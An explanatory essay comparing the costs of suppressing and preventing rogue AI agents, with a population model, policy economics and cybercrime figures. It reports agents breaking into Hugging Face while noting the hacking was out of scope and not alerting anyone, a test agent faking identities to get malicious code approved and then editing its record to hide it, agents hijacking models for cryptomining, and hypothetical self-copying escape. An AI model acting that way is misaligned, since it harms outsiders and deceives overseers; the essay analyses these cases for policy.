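# The Cost of Suppressing Rogue AI Agents Compared with Preventing Them

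## What rogue agents are and the two ways of paying for them

A rogue AI agent is one that breaks the law or acts against the wishes of its operator or the people it affects. Some run scams, some break into computers, and some may in time copy themselves from machine to machine. A society can pay to reduce their number in two ways. Suppression means finding rogue agents that are already running, shutting them down and cleaning up after them. Prevention means spending money earlier, for example on safer training or tighter test environments, so that fewer agents go rogue and those that do have less room to spread. Suppression costs something every year for as long as new rogue agents keep coming, while prevention costs most at the start and pays off only if it stops enough of them from appearing.

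Funders can pay for both suppression and prevention, but a dollar spent on one can't be spent on the other. How to split the money depends on some fairly technical facts about what agents are, where they run and who runs them.

### Agents and what they run on

A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when software around it turns the text into commands, runs them and feeds the results back. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes this as a loop in which the model plans how to make progress on a task, acts with its tools, observes what happened, and repeats. The study calls the software that drives the loop a harness and uses "scaffold" only for the extra tools and memory. Elsewhere, "scaffold" usually means everything around the model that lets it use tools and work over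 many steps.

The model and its scaffold can run in different places and belong to different people, which affects how hard an agent is to stop. A scaffold may run on a cheap server while the model runs in its developer's data centre, in which case the developer can stop the agent by closing the account. The developer loses this option if it publishes the model's weights, which are its trained parameters, because anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model and nobody can recall it.

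People who lack the hardware can use a compute provider, a company that rents out servers or graphics processors (the chips that run large models) or sells access to the models themselves. Compute providers are therefore one place where a takedown can happen. A takedown is a single act of removal, such as closing an account or seizing a server.

A botnet is a network of hijacked computers that one party controls, mostly without the owners' knowledge. Press reports in 2026 used the word more loosely. Ortutay (2026), in *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, defined it as a network of AI bots linked together with malware. Police and security companies have years of experience taking down botnets of hijacked computers, but it is unclear how much of that experience applies to networks of AI agents.

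### Who runs the agent

For purposes of cost, the most useful thing to know about a rogue agent is who is behind it.

Rogue agents are often run by criminals, and they harm other people by doing what their operators want. In 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported that hackers had used its AI in an attack on about 30 companies and government agencies. According to *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026), Anthropic thought the hackers very likely belonged to a Chinese state-sponsored group, so "criminal" here has to include governments. In October 2026, *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* (Fadilpašić, 2026) described a more ordinary case, in which a malicious agent looked for exposed language models to hijack and recruited other agents into a cryptomining operation, which uses computing power to earn cryptocurrency.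 If defenders shut down an agent like this, its operator can start another, so they have to keep paying for as long as the crime is profitable. If the criminal uses a model with open weights, the developer can't stop the agent by closing an account.

In other cases an agent exceeds the limits that a legitimate operator set, or thought it had set. The best-known example is the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. Glyn Moody's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Techdirt, 2026) describes another, from a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. The agent invented several human identities and used them to persuade a real maintainer of an open-source project to approve malicious code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Removing such an agent usually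 costs little, because the operator can shut it down and has every reason to do so. Most of the cost comes from detecting the behaviour and repairing the damage to outsiders. Prevention is also simpler to organise, because the operator decides what the agent can access.

The remaining possibility is an agent that copies itself and that nobody runs. In Ortutay's report, Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technologies, described one way this could happen. An agent gets itself running on hardware outside its developer's control, either paying for the service itself or running without the knowledge of the people who pay. It then spreads by hacking more machines or finding money to rent them. Defenders would have no operator to arrest or sue. The number of agents would also no longer depend on how many people launch them, as it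 does in the other cases, because running agents would produce new ones. If defenders removed them more slowly than they multiplied, the yearly bill would rise even if nobody launched any more.

These categories overlap. A criminal could release a self-copying agent and lose control of it, and an agent that slips its operator's limits could end up with no operator. A few incidents are also hard to classify. Furze (2026), in *Rogue AI*, mentions an Australian gym-goer who lost a place on a waitlist to somebody else's AI assistant. The assistant may have done what its user wanted, so it counts as rogue only under the broadest clause of the definition, which covers the people an agent affects. Nobody will fund a takedown over one lost waitlist place, but the losses could add up if such cases become common enough.

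### What had happened by December 2026

Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, sorts incidents by what the agent does. Breaking in means getting unauthorised access to a system, by technical means or by trickery. Breaking out means leaving the environment that was supposed to contain the agent. In a full escape, the agent goes further and runs on machines outside its developer's control. Insider infiltration means working against an organisation from inside it. Sourbut wrote in October 2026 that breaking in and breaking out had happened, and that full escape and infiltration remained hypothetical, "but perhaps nearby".

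This typology corresponds reasonably well to who runs the agent. Criminals' agents break in, while agents that exceed their limits break out and sometimes then break in somewhere else, as at Hugging Face. An agent that nobody runs would first have to escape fully, or someone would have to release and abandon it. By late 2026, there had been agents run by criminals and agents that exceeded their limits, but no confirmed case of a self-copying agent without an operator. Infiltration does not correspond to any one kind of operator, because a spy agency could plant such an agent and a company could deploy one by accident.

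Later reports also give no sign of a self-copying agent that nobody runs. At the end of October, Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, still described self-replication as something Anthropic warned would come soon. A month later, Miner (2026), in *"The AI Escaped" Is Four Different Stories*, sorted the year's headlines about escaped AI into a model that exploited its way out of containment, a misconfigured test, a weakness in what a host machine trusts, and a controlled study. None of these is a self-copying agent that nobody runs. Headlines are weak evidence of absence, though, since an agent that hid well would not produce any.

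In June, *'You can't patch your way out of it'* (Page, 2026) reported that researchers had built AI that spreads between devices without human guidance in an experiment. Experts disagree about how close this is to happening outside experiments. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September 2026 that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Ortutay that copying on that scale is "completely unrealistic", because the smartest current models need massive data centres and few places in the world could host them. His argument is a good one for the largest models but weaker for smaller ones, which run on much more ordinary equipment and may be capable enough for fraud or cryptomining.

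Break-ins by AI agents have happened and full escape has not, which matters when choosing between suppression and prevention. Cybercriminals were breaking into computers long before AI agents existed, and Sourbut puts the damage at trillions of dollars a year while calling the problem "largely manageable". The question for break-ins by agents is how much they add to that damage. Because full escape has not happened, any estimate of its cost has to come from laboratory results and from comparison with older kinds of malware.

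### The dispute over the word "rogue"

Many people who follow these incidents dislike the word "rogue." Moody complains in Techdirt that "going rogue" is an unhelpful anthropomorphism that makes for good headlines but hinders understanding. Vishal Misra, a vice dean of computing and AI at Columbia University, told Ortutay that OpenAI's agents did what training had rewarded them for, including communicating with each other, in a test environment so lax that no security engineer would have let it run. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne who also sits on an OpenAI advisory council, called the Hugging Face break-in negligence. An expert quoted in Scientific American said the agent had a task and cheated.

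The Hugging Face break-in shows that "they did what they were told" is too simple. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), the agents' own messages often described the hacking as outside the task, but most of the agents carried on. None of the roughly 1,200 agents alerted OpenAI. Misra's claim still holds because it is about training, and a system can write "this is out of scope" and still do what training rewarded.

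"Rogue" describes what an agent does and whom it harms. An agent can fit that description without wanting anything, so using the word doesn't require a view about what goes on inside the agent. Reid and colleagues use the word "plans" in a similar way, to mean only that a system produces outputs that people would associate with planning if a human had produced them.

Despite the objection, the cost question still matters in practice because victims have to respond before they know what they are dealing with. Hugging Face announced on July 16, 2026 that it had notified law enforcement about an attacker who was using an AI agent. The Economist's *Why the OpenAI escape is the most worrying AI mishap yet* (2026) reports that it emerged only on July 21 that there was no human attacker. The company had to investigate and call the police whether or not a human was behind the attack.

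The critics do have a point about who should pay. Higgins (2026) argues in *There are no "rogue" AI agents* that the word "rogue" excuses companies such as OpenAI by presenting behavior they failed to restrict as the agent's independent act. If Misra and Guerrero-Saade are right about the test environment, prevention there would also have been cheap, because it required only ordinary security practice applied in advance. This supports prevention where a careless operator is at fault, but it has little bearing on criminals, who want their agents to do harm and have no reason to sandbox them better.

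### Recurring, upfront and external costs

The cost of suppression mostly recurs every year. It has two parts: what defenders spend on finding and removing agents, and the damage agents do before anyone removes them. A cheap takedown can therefore be expensive overall if it comes late. Much of the cost of prevention is upfront, paid once before the benefit, but some of it usually recurs because safeguards need upkeep and attackers learn to get around them.

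To compare a yearly bill with a single payment, economists convert both into present value, the sum that would cover a future cost if someone set it aside today. Money set aside earns a return in the meantime, so a later cost needs a smaller sum now. If *C* is a cost due in *t* years and *d* is the discount rate, the yearly return that the money could earn, then

present value = *C* / (1 + *d*)^*t*

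At a discount rate of 5%, a dollar due in ten years has a present value of about 61 cents. Adding the present values of each year's payment gives the present value of the whole stream. As an invented example, suppose suppression costs $10 million at the end of every year. At 5%, ten years of these payments have a present value of about $77 million. If the payments never stop, their present value is *C* / *d*, the annual cost divided by the discount rate, which is $200 million.

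The choice of discount rate can decide whether prevention is worth its cost. At 10%, the same endless stream is worth only $100 million today. A prevention programme that cost $150 million now and permanently removed the need for suppression would therefore be worth paying for at 5% but not at 10%. People can disagree in good faith about which rate is right. A programme that worked for only ten years would not be worth $150 million at either rate.

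These sums assume that one party pays for everything and receives all the benefit, which is rarely true of rogue agents. They often create external costs, which fall on someone other than the party that caused them. For example, the maintainer whom the UK institute's agent deceived had no part in the test. Furze also mentions an Asia-Pacific government that lost 2,500 personnel records to a swarm of open-source agents. For a criminal, nearly all the harm is external, which makes the business attractive.

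External costs lead developers to spend less on prevention than would be worthwhile for society as a whole. Suppose a developer could spend $50 million on prevention and avoid harm with a present value of $200 million, of which only $30 million would fall on the developer. The developer would lose $20 million by spending the money, although society as a whole would gain $150 million. Laws that make developers liable for harm to outsiders are meant to narrow this gap by shifting part of the external cost onto the developer.

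Suppression has the same weakness, because a compute provider that pays staff to hunt for rogue agents on its servers mainly protects other companies' customers, and may lose some business by closing accounts. The organisations that would gain most are often poorly placed to buy protection themselves. Ortutay notes that a company like Google could strengthen its defences, while schools, hospitals and water systems can take years to patch their software.

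## Comparing a yearly suppression bill with the cost of prevention

The yearly cost of suppression depends mostly on how many rogue agents are running at once, because each one does harm until defenders remove it. A small model, like those biologists use for animal populations, gives that number from three rates.

The arrival rate *a* is the number of new rogue agents per year that do not descend from ones already running. The growth rate *g* is the number of new copies that each running agent makes per year. The removal rate *r* is the share of running agents that defenders remove per year, and it can be well above 1 because most agents may last much less than a year. At *r* = 12 an agent lasts a month on average, and at *r* = 4 it lasts three months. With *N* agents running,

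change in *N* per year = *a* + *gN* − *rN*

Suppose defenders remove agents faster than the agents copy themselves, so that *r* is larger than *g*. While *N* is small, arrivals push it up. As it rises, the same removal rate takes out more agents each year, until removals match arrivals and copies together. *N* then settles at

*N* = *a* / (*r* − *g*)

If *r* is no larger than *g*, removals never catch up and *N* grows without limit.

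An agent that lasts 1/*r* years and makes *g* copies a year leaves *g*/*r* copies behind on average. Epidemiologists use a similar ratio for infectious diseases, the number of people one patient infects. As long as *g*/*r* stays below 1, every line of copies eventually dies out. At a ratio of 0.5, one arrival leads on average to two agents, counting itself, and at 0.9 it leads to ten.

Many criminal agents never copy themselves, so *g* is zero and *N* settles at *a*/*r* no matter how slow removal is. But *g* can be above zero even for an agent that somebody runs, such as the one that recruited other agents into a cryptomining operation in October 2026.

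The yearly bill follows from *N*:

yearly bill = *F* + (*h* + *kr*)*N*

*F* is the fixed yearly cost of defence, such as staff and monitoring tools. *h* is the harm one agent does in a year of running. *k* is the cost of one takedown. Defenders carry out *rN* takedowns a year, so they spend *krN* a year on them.

### An invented example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 rogue agents arrive per year, that each makes two copies per year, and that defenders remove each agent after a month on average. Suppose also that a running agent does $1 million of harm per year, a takedown costs $50,000, and fixed defences cost $20 million a year.

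Ten agents then run at a time, since 100 / (12 − 2) = 10, and they do $10 million of harm a year. Defenders carry out 120 takedowns a year, 100 for the arrivals and 20 for the copies, at a cost of $6 million. With the fixed defences, the bill comes to $36 million a year. If this continued forever, its present value at a 5% discount rate would be $720 million.

Now suppose that safer training halves arrivals, so that five agents run at a time. The yearly bill falls to $28 million rather than halving, because defenders need the same monitoring as before. The saving of $8 million a year has a present value of $160 million, which is the most worth paying upfront for a programme that halves arrivals permanently. If the programme's effect lasted ten years, it would be worth about $62 million.

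Slower removal changes these sums a good deal. If agents last three months instead of one, 50 of them run at a time and the bill is $80 million a year. Halving arrivals then saves $30 million a year, worth $600 million upfront. The same calculation for other removal rates gives:

| Average time before removal | *r* | Copies per agent (*g*/*r*) | Agents running | Yearly bill | Upfront value of halving arrivals |
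|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 days | 24 | 0.08 | 4.5 | $30m | $100m |
| 1 month | 12 | 0.17 | 10 | $36m | $160m |
| 2 months | 6 | 0.33 | 25 | $52.5m | $325m |
| 3 months | 4 | 0.5 | 50 | $80m | $600m |
| 4 months | 3 | 0.67 | 100 | $135m | $1.15bn |
| about 5 months | 2.5 | 0.8 | 200 | $245m | $2.25bn |
| 6 months | 2 | 1 | no limit | no limit | see below |

Prevention becomes more valuable as removal slows because each agent that arrives does harm for longer and leaves more copies. The copies matter most near the threshold, where the number of agents running doubles if the average agent survives for about five months instead of four.

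Removing agents faster is an alternative to preventing arrivals, and doing one makes the other less valuable. Cutting an agent's average life from three months to one lowers the yearly bill from $80 million to $36 million, which is worth $880 million upfront. After that, halving arrivals is worth only $160 million. A $600 million estimate of prevention's value therefore holds only if takedowns don't get faster in the meantime. Faster detection also costs money, but defenders who take three months could spend up to $44 million more a year to get down to one month without losing money overall.

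Prevention can also target copying, for instance by making it harder for an agent to rent servers without a human customer. At *r* = 12, halving *g* saves about $1.5 million a year, much less than halving arrivals. At *r* = 2.5, it saves $150 million a year, compared with $112.5 million for halving arrivals. The two save the same amount when *g*/*r* is two thirds, and halving *g* saves more when the ratio is higher.

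Once copying outpaces removal, reducing arrivals only delays the growth. With *g* = 2 and *r* = 1, and no agents at the start, about 14,700 would be running after five years. Halving arrivals would halve that number, but the population would still double about every eight months, so it would reach 14,700 about eight months later. To stop the growth, defenders would have to bring *g* below *r*.

In practice, it may be hard to tell which side of the threshold one is on. At *r* = 12, the number of agents closes half the gap to its settled level in about 25 days, but at *r* = 2.5 this takes around 17 months, and during that time the rising count looks a lot like runaway growth.

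### Reducing the chance of a loss or its size

In 1972, the economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker distinguished two ways of dealing with a risk besides buying insurance. Self-protection, such as a burglar alarm, lowers the chance of a loss, while self-insurance, such as a fire sprinkler, lowers its size. Safer training is self-protection because it makes a rogue agent less likely to appear. A quick takedown looks like self-insurance because it limits the damage from one that has already appeared.

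Taking down a self-copying agent ends its own harm and also prevents the copies it would have made. This is why the removal rate has a large effect near the threshold, and why the choice between suppression and prevention is less clear-cut for these agents than for house fires.

Even cautious funders have a reason to hesitate before paying for prevention. If they spend $150 million to halve arrivals and a very damaging agent still gets through, they lose the $150 million on top of the damage. Money spent on limiting damage helps in that bad year. The model doesn't reflect this difference because it is based on average costs and leaves out how much they vary.

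Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, asked the narrower question of how much a firm should spend to protect a set of information from attack. Their result is well known in computer security, often as the rule that a firm should spend no more than 37% of its expected loss. How far this rule applies depends on the details of the result.

In their model, *L* is the loss from a breach multiplied by the chance of an attack, and *v* is the chance that an attack succeeds if the firm buys no further security. The expected loss is therefore *vL*. If the firm spends *z*, the chance of success falls to *S*(*z*, *v*), and the firm chooses *z* to maximise

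expected net benefit = [*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*)]*L* − *z*

It should keep spending until another dollar reduces the expected loss by exactly a dollar. Gordon and Loeb worked this out for two families of functions that describe how spending lowers the chance of a breach:

*S* = *v* / (*αz* + 1)^*β*   and   *S* = *v*^(*αz* + 1)

Here *α* and *β* measure how productive the spending is. In both families, the best amount to spend is always less than roughly 37% of the expected loss (*vL*/*e*, where *e* is about 2.718), and often much less.

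The reason is diminishing returns. Suppose, in the first family with *β* = 1 and *α* = 0.00001, that a firm faces a potential loss of $400,000 and any attack would succeed if it spent nothing. The first $100,000 of spending halves the chance of a breach and saves $200,000. The next $100,000 would only reduce the chance from a half to a third, saving about $67,000. The firm should stop at $100,000, a quarter of its expected loss.

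In the second family, with the same *L* and *α*, the firm should spend nothing if the chance that an attack succeeds is below about 10% or above about 70%. Highly exposed information costs too much to protect. Something similar may be true of a model whose weights are already public, where a developer could spend a lot on stopping misuse and achieve little.

Gordon and Loeb assume a firm that cares only about average losses and makes a single decision. They also assume that the firm already has some security, so new spending brings no new fixed costs, and that it can buy more in small increments. The bound can fail without that last assumption. For example, a single fix that costs $90,000 and removes a $100,000 expected loss is worth buying. Gordon and Loeb exclude catastrophic losses and say they did not intend the model for national or public assets.

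Gordon and Loeb assume that a firm can't affect how often attacks come, and for rogue agents this is the assumption that matters most. It is reasonable for a hospital deciding what to spend on its own network, but wrong for a developer or a government, whose prevention spending is meant to reduce the number of attackers. In the invented example, rogue agents cost $16 million a year on top of the fixed defences, so halving arrivals is worth $8 million a year. That share is above Gordon and Loeb's 37% limit but doesn't contradict it, because the limit applies to a victim's spending on its own protection.

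### Rules beforehand or liability afterwards

Society can get companies to pay for prevention by setting safety rules in advance or by making them pay for harm afterwards. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) lists four factors that determine which works better: whether the authorities or private parties know more about the risk, whether those who cause harm can afford to pay for it, whether anyone will sue them, and what each system costs to administer.

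Shavell's companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), models part of this argument mathematically. Under liability, a company compares the cost of taking care with what it expects to pay after an accident. It can't pay more than it owns, and it pays nothing if nobody sues. For example, if a company with $200 million in assets could cause $1 billion of harm and has a 50% chance of being sued for it, the company will act as if the harm were only $100 million and take too little care.

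Rules don't have this weakness, but a regulator can't see how risky each company is, so in the model it sets one standard for everyone. The best single standard suits a company of average risk, so safer companies spend too much on care and riskier ones too little. Shavell finds that combining rules with liability is often best, because liability pushes the riskier companies beyond the minimum and the regulator can set that minimum lower. If companies have little to fear from lawsuits, though, liability adds nothing to what the rule achieves.

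The choice between liability and safety rules set in advance depends on who runs the agent. Liability suits a well-funded company whose own agent escapes its limits, since the company knows its test environment better than any regulator and can pay for a good deal of damage. Criminals are hard to sue and won't follow safety standards, so both methods have to target the developers and compute providers that criminals rely on. The case for rules in advance is strongest for a self-copying agent that nobody runs, because its victims might never trace it to a developer and the harm could exceed what any developer owns.

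In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) asked 24 US-based experts about 11 categories of legal and policy measures over three rounds, and the experts expressed limited optimism about either suppression or prevention. They answered in January and February 2025, before the break-ins of 2026, and might answer differently now.

### Prevention and control of invasive species

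Ecologists have compared prevention with control for species that arrive from elsewhere and multiply, as self-copying agents would. Leung, Lodge and colleagues (2002), in *An ounce of prevention or a pound of cure*, studied zebra mussels, small shellfish that clog the water pipes of power plants. They estimated from records of 95 Michigan lakes that an uninvaded lake had a 0.7% chance of invasion each month. They then calculated how much worse off an invasion would leave a power plant, even if the plant treated its pipes with toxins on the best possible schedule.

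Leung and colleagues found that reducing the chance of invasion by a tenth, from 0.7% to 0.63% a month, would be worth up to $324,000 a year for one lake with a power plant. This implies that an invasion costs about $39 million in total. In 2001 the US Fish and Wildlife Service gave all the states combined $825,000 to deal with aquatic invaders in every lake. They concluded that the United States was spending too little on prevention.

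However, the $324,000 is the value of the reduction, and the researchers had no data on its cost. They thought it would probably cost much less, and mentioned that a full-time inspection station would be cheaper. The comparison with the federal budget also slightly favors their case because most lakes have no power plant, although the estimate leaves out harm to wildlife.

In a separate, hypothetical example, Leung and colleagues varied how far ahead society looks. Over 25 years, prevention was a good investment, and a lake that was already invaded ended up with about half the welfare of one protected in time. Over five years, the best policy for an uninvaded lake was to spend nothing on prevention. Election cycles and corporate budgets are often shorter than five years, so some of those who neglect prevention may not have miscalculated. Even over 25 years, the best policy left some risk,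 because removing the rest cost more than it was worth.

Nobody can clear zebra mussels from a whole lake once they have settled in, so control only limits the damage. In that respect, the mussels resemble a population of rogue agents for which *g* exceeds *r*. They are a poor guide to agents that defenders can remove faster than they multiply, and the comparison makes prevention look better than it would for most of the rogue agents known by 2026. Criminals, unlike mussels, also change their methods in response to inspections.

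### Cost-benefit studies of AI incidents

In October 2025 the American research organisation RAND applied this kind of reasoning to AI in a report on what would have to be true for the benefits of preventing, mitigating and responding to AI risks to justify the costs. Working backwards from the cost makes sense when data are scarce.

In the invented example, suppose a programme that permanently halves arrivals costs $300 million. It breaks even when *r* is 6.4, so it is worth buying if rogue agents survive more than about 57 days on average. People may find it easier to agree on whether agents last longer than two months than on the exact value of prevention.

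The harm per agent, *h*, is much harder to estimate. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) writes that in 2025 he and his RAND colleague David Frelinger set out plausible AI incidents, using cyber incidents, accidents and natural disasters as analogies. The costs ranged from millions of dollars to billions or more. If a running agent did $10 million of harm a year instead of $1 million, halving arrivals at *r* = 12 would be worth about $1.06 billion rather than $160 million. With a range as wide as Jackson's, the choice of *h* can easily matter more than any other input to the model.

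Jackson also gives a reason to keep paying for defences however well prevention works. He draws on Charles Perrow's argument that complex systems with tightly connected parts will sometimes fail in ways that nobody foresaw. If AI agents are such systems, some will go wrong despite every precaution, and *a* will never reach zero. Jackson concludes that countries and companies should judge AI by the benefits left after paying for such incidents, and should invest in withstanding them.

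### What the model leaves out

In the model, every takedown is final, but criminals can replace the agents they lose. If they replace half of them, a removal rate of 12 has the effect of a rate of 6. In the example, 25 agents would then run at a time instead of 10, and the bill would rise from $36 million to $60 million.

It also gives every agent the same chance of removal, which could be a serious mistake. Suppose that 95 of every 100 arrivals last about 15 days, while the other five hide well and last a year, and that each agent's copies hide as well as it does. The average arrival still lasts about a month, as in the example, so defenders who watched only the average would think they had the problem under control. But at two copies a year, each well-hidden agent makes two copies before defenders find it, so the number of well-hidden agents grows without limit.

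The arrival rate is unlikely to stay constant either. In the model in Sytsma (2026), *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, more people find a dangerous AI capability worth acquiring as it becomes cheaper to reproduce, so the burden of enforcement grows even if policy doesn't change. If arrivals in the example rose by 3% a year, halving them would be worth about $400 million instead of $160 million. Sytsma expects measures such as export controls and cloud access rules to delay the spread of a capability rather than contain it permanently. He recommends using that time to build defences, and choosing enforcement methods whose costs rise slowly as the number of people to watch increases. This supports spending on both prevention, to delay the growth in arrivals, and suppression, to deal with that growth when it comes.

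Growth can't continue without limit, because agents would eventually run out of machines to use. Leung and colleagues allow for this crowding in their hypothetical example. But the limit may be too high to be very reassuring, and defenders could reach their own limit sooner, since they can carry out only so many takedowns in a year.

The bill also omits the cost of false alarms, in which defenders shut down a harmless agent, and of the useful work that stricter safeguards would prevent. If a developer halved arrivals by making its model refuse many legitimate requests, its customers could lose more than the $8 million a year that everybody else saved.

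Finally, an average harm of $1 million per agent can leave out a small chance of disaster. If each agent-year carried a one in 10,000 chance of causing $100 billion of damage, that would add $10 million to *h*, ten times the ordinary harm. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* applies similar arithmetic to deaths. American policymakers value a life at roughly $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. If the risk is spread over two decades, this could justify spending 5% of GDP every year to reduce it. Whether to do so depends on how much of the risk the money would remove and on how likely the disaster is, which nobody has been able to measure for rogue agents.

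## What cybercrime already costs and who pays

Nobody has measured how much harm a rogue agent does in a year or how much it costs to watch for one. The closest comparison with a long record is cybercrime. Police and companies have been suppressing it for decades without expecting to eliminate it, and a criminal's agent does much the same work as a human scammer or hacker. The record shows roughly what permanent suppression costs and, more clearly, who pays for it.

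### Four kinds of cost

In 2011 Detica, a consultancy owned by the arms company BAE, put the cost of cybercrime to Britain at £27 billion a year, about 1.8% of GDP. Few experts believed the figure, and the Ministry of Defence asked a group of academics what anyone could know about the cost. *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (Anderson, Barton and colleagues, 2012) started by separating four quantities.

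Criminal revenue is what criminals take in before their expenses. Direct losses are what victims lose, including stolen money and time spent resetting accounts. Indirect losses come from the existence of the crime, whether or not a particular attempt succeeds. For example, banks lose business when customers stop trusting online banking, and people have to clean up computers hijacked by a botnet. Defence costs cover antivirus software, spam filters and the police, along with the nuisance defences cause, such as an important email lost in the spam folder. The total cost to society is the sum of direct losses, indirect losses and defence costs. It excludes criminal revenue because most of that money is already counted in direct losses.

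Defending against cybercrime can cost far more than the criminals earn from it. In 2010 one botnet sent about a third of the world's spam and earned its owners around $2.7 million, mostly from knock-off medicines. Anderson and colleagues estimate that the world probably spent more than $1 billion preventing spam. If a third of that spending was due to this botnet, defenders spent over $120 for every dollar the owners earned.

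The botnet's owners earned so little partly because filters kept their messages away from buyers, so this ratio is a poor measure of waste, although Anderson and colleagues do conclude that society is "extremely inefficient at fighting cybercrime". Removing the botnet would not have saved a third of the money, since email companies would still have needed filters for the rest of the spam. In the model of the yearly bill, most of this spending belongs in *F*, the fixed cost of defence, which doesn't fall much when a few attackers disappear. The spending figure is very uncertain. MIT Technology Review's *No One Knows How Much Cybercrime Really Costs* (2016) cites researchers at Microsoft and Google who put the cost of spam at $20 billion a year.

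Anderson and colleagues also estimated what the world spent each year on botnets and general defences:

| Cost | Worldwide, per year | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning up infected computers | $10bn | their owners |
| Companies' general defences | $10bn | companies |
| Antivirus software | $3.4bn | mostly households and companies |
| Fixing flaws in released software | $1bn | software makers |
| Law enforcement | $400m | taxpayers |
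| Clean-up by internet providers | $40m | internet providers |

They refused to add such figures up, because a total would look more exact than it was, and they trusted some entries only to the order of magnitude. The clean-up figure is particularly weak. It rests mainly on a 2007 survey of American households that they call highly questionable, and they reached the world total by multiplying a cautious British guess by 20.

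The costs of new computer crimes are divided differently from those of older crimes. In Canada in 2003, crime of all kinds cost victims $47 billion, while the justice system cost $13 billion and private defences $10 billion. From the new crimes, criminals earned perhaps a couple of dollars a year per citizen, while indirect losses and defence came to at least ten times as much. If rogue agents follow this pattern, most of their cost will come from indirect losses and defence rather than from what they steal.

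### What changed by 2019

Seven years later, Anderson, Barton and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime*, found much the same pattern. About half of all property crime had moved online, as they had guessed in 2012. Newer crimes included cryptocurrency theft and business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as a boss or supplier to redirect a payment. The study covers 22 crimes and, as the cyber insurer Coalition points out, concentrates on those against individuals, so it is a weaker guide to what companies lose.

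Some prevention had worked. Payment fraud had more than doubled in value but had fallen slightly as a share of all payments. In the talk *Plus Ça Change*, Clayton (2019), who worked on the study, credited better analysis of transactions and cards that require a PIN. Banks had good reason to invest in both, because they often have to refund the customer. But in the 2012 study, the researchers suspected that British banks had reduced their reported losses partly by pushing the cost of fraud onto shops and cardholders.

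Other crimes shrank because conditions changed. According to Clayton, fraud against company phone systems fell from about $5 billion a year to $3.9 billion as phone calls got cheaper. Fake antivirus scams almost disappeared, but tech-support scams grew very quickly in the same period. Clayton also predicted that business email compromise would fall once accountants got better at stopping it, but reported American losses rose from $1.3 billion in 2018 to $3 billion by 2025.

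Both studies recommend spending less in anticipation of cybercrime, on things like antivirus software and firewalls, and more on catching the people responsible. The spending that Anderson and colleagues would cut goes on potential victims' own defences, which do little to reduce the number of attackers. An arrest ends the criminal's current attacks and prevents later ones, so it raises the removal rate and lowers the arrival rate. The recommendation therefore doesn't show that suppression is better than prevention. Neither study compared arrests with measures at the source, such as training a model to refuse to help criminals.

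The advice also works only if the police can arrest someone. Anderson and colleagues thought arresting spammers made more sense than filtering their spam, but the Russian state had not co-operated enough to make the arrests possible. If an agent copies itself and nobody runs it, there is no one to arrest in any country.

### Losses reported to the FBI

The newest official American figures come from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which is based on complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. Victims reported losses of $20.9 billion in 2025, 26% more than in 2024 and about five times the $4.2 billion of 2020. Complaints grew by only about a quarter over those five years, to just over a million, so most of the increase came from a larger average loss per complaint.

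Fraud accounted for 85% of the money, including $8.6 billion lost to investment scams. Reported losses from technical attacks were much smaller, at $32 million for ransomware, which locks a victim's computers until the victim pays, and $14 million for botnets. But the ransomware figure usually leaves out lost business, wages and repairs, and some victims report no loss. *Who Pays?*, Surnow's August 2026 analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, mentions a law firm that paid a $19 million ransom in 2026. That is more than half of what all American victims reported losing to ransomware the previous year.

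For 2025, the FBI also began counting complaints that mention AI. It received 22,364, with losses of $893 million, or about 4% of all reported losses. The average loss was almost $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints. About 70% of the money went to investment scams, in which criminals use AI to hold thousands of different conversations at once or to fake videos of celebrities.

Most of the uses that the FBI describes involve a person using AI to write text or clone a voice, rather than an agent acting on its own over many steps, so the AI-related complaints are not a count of rogue agents. Only 12 of them concerned botnets and 16 concerned ransomware. Whether a complaint is labelled AI-related also depends on what victims notice. The FBI believes that many people who lose money in investment scams don't realise how much AI was involved, and some victims may blame AI for the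 work of a persuasive human.

Suppression reduces these losses. The FBI credits one operation against cryptocurrency investment scams with preventing more than $500 million of losses since 2024, but victims reported losing $7.2 billion to such scams in 2025 alone.

Complaint totals omit losses that victims don't report, so campaigners scale them up. The Consumer Federation of America estimates that online crime cost Americans $148 billion in 2025 and that AI-enabled fraud cost them $6.3 billion, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). Both figures are about seven times the FBI's. Using the same multiplier for both assumes that victims of AI fraud report it as often as other victims do, which is doubtful if many of them never find out that AI was involved.

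### Why totals in the trillions are unreliable

Much larger figures circulate, including Sourbut's figure of trillions of dollars a year for the damage from cybercrime. One of the largest is a forecast, not a measurement of losses. The Australian Institute of Criminology's *Estimating the cost of pure cybercrime to Australian individuals* (2021) reports that in November 2020 a cybersecurity company predicted the global cost would grow by 15% a year and reach $10.5 trillion a year by 2025.

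A rough check suggests that the figure is far too high, at least for losses. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If the whole world lost the same share of its output as the Consumer Federation estimates Americans lose, the total would be around $600 billion. Lost business and defence spending would have to be more than 15 times that amount to make up the difference.

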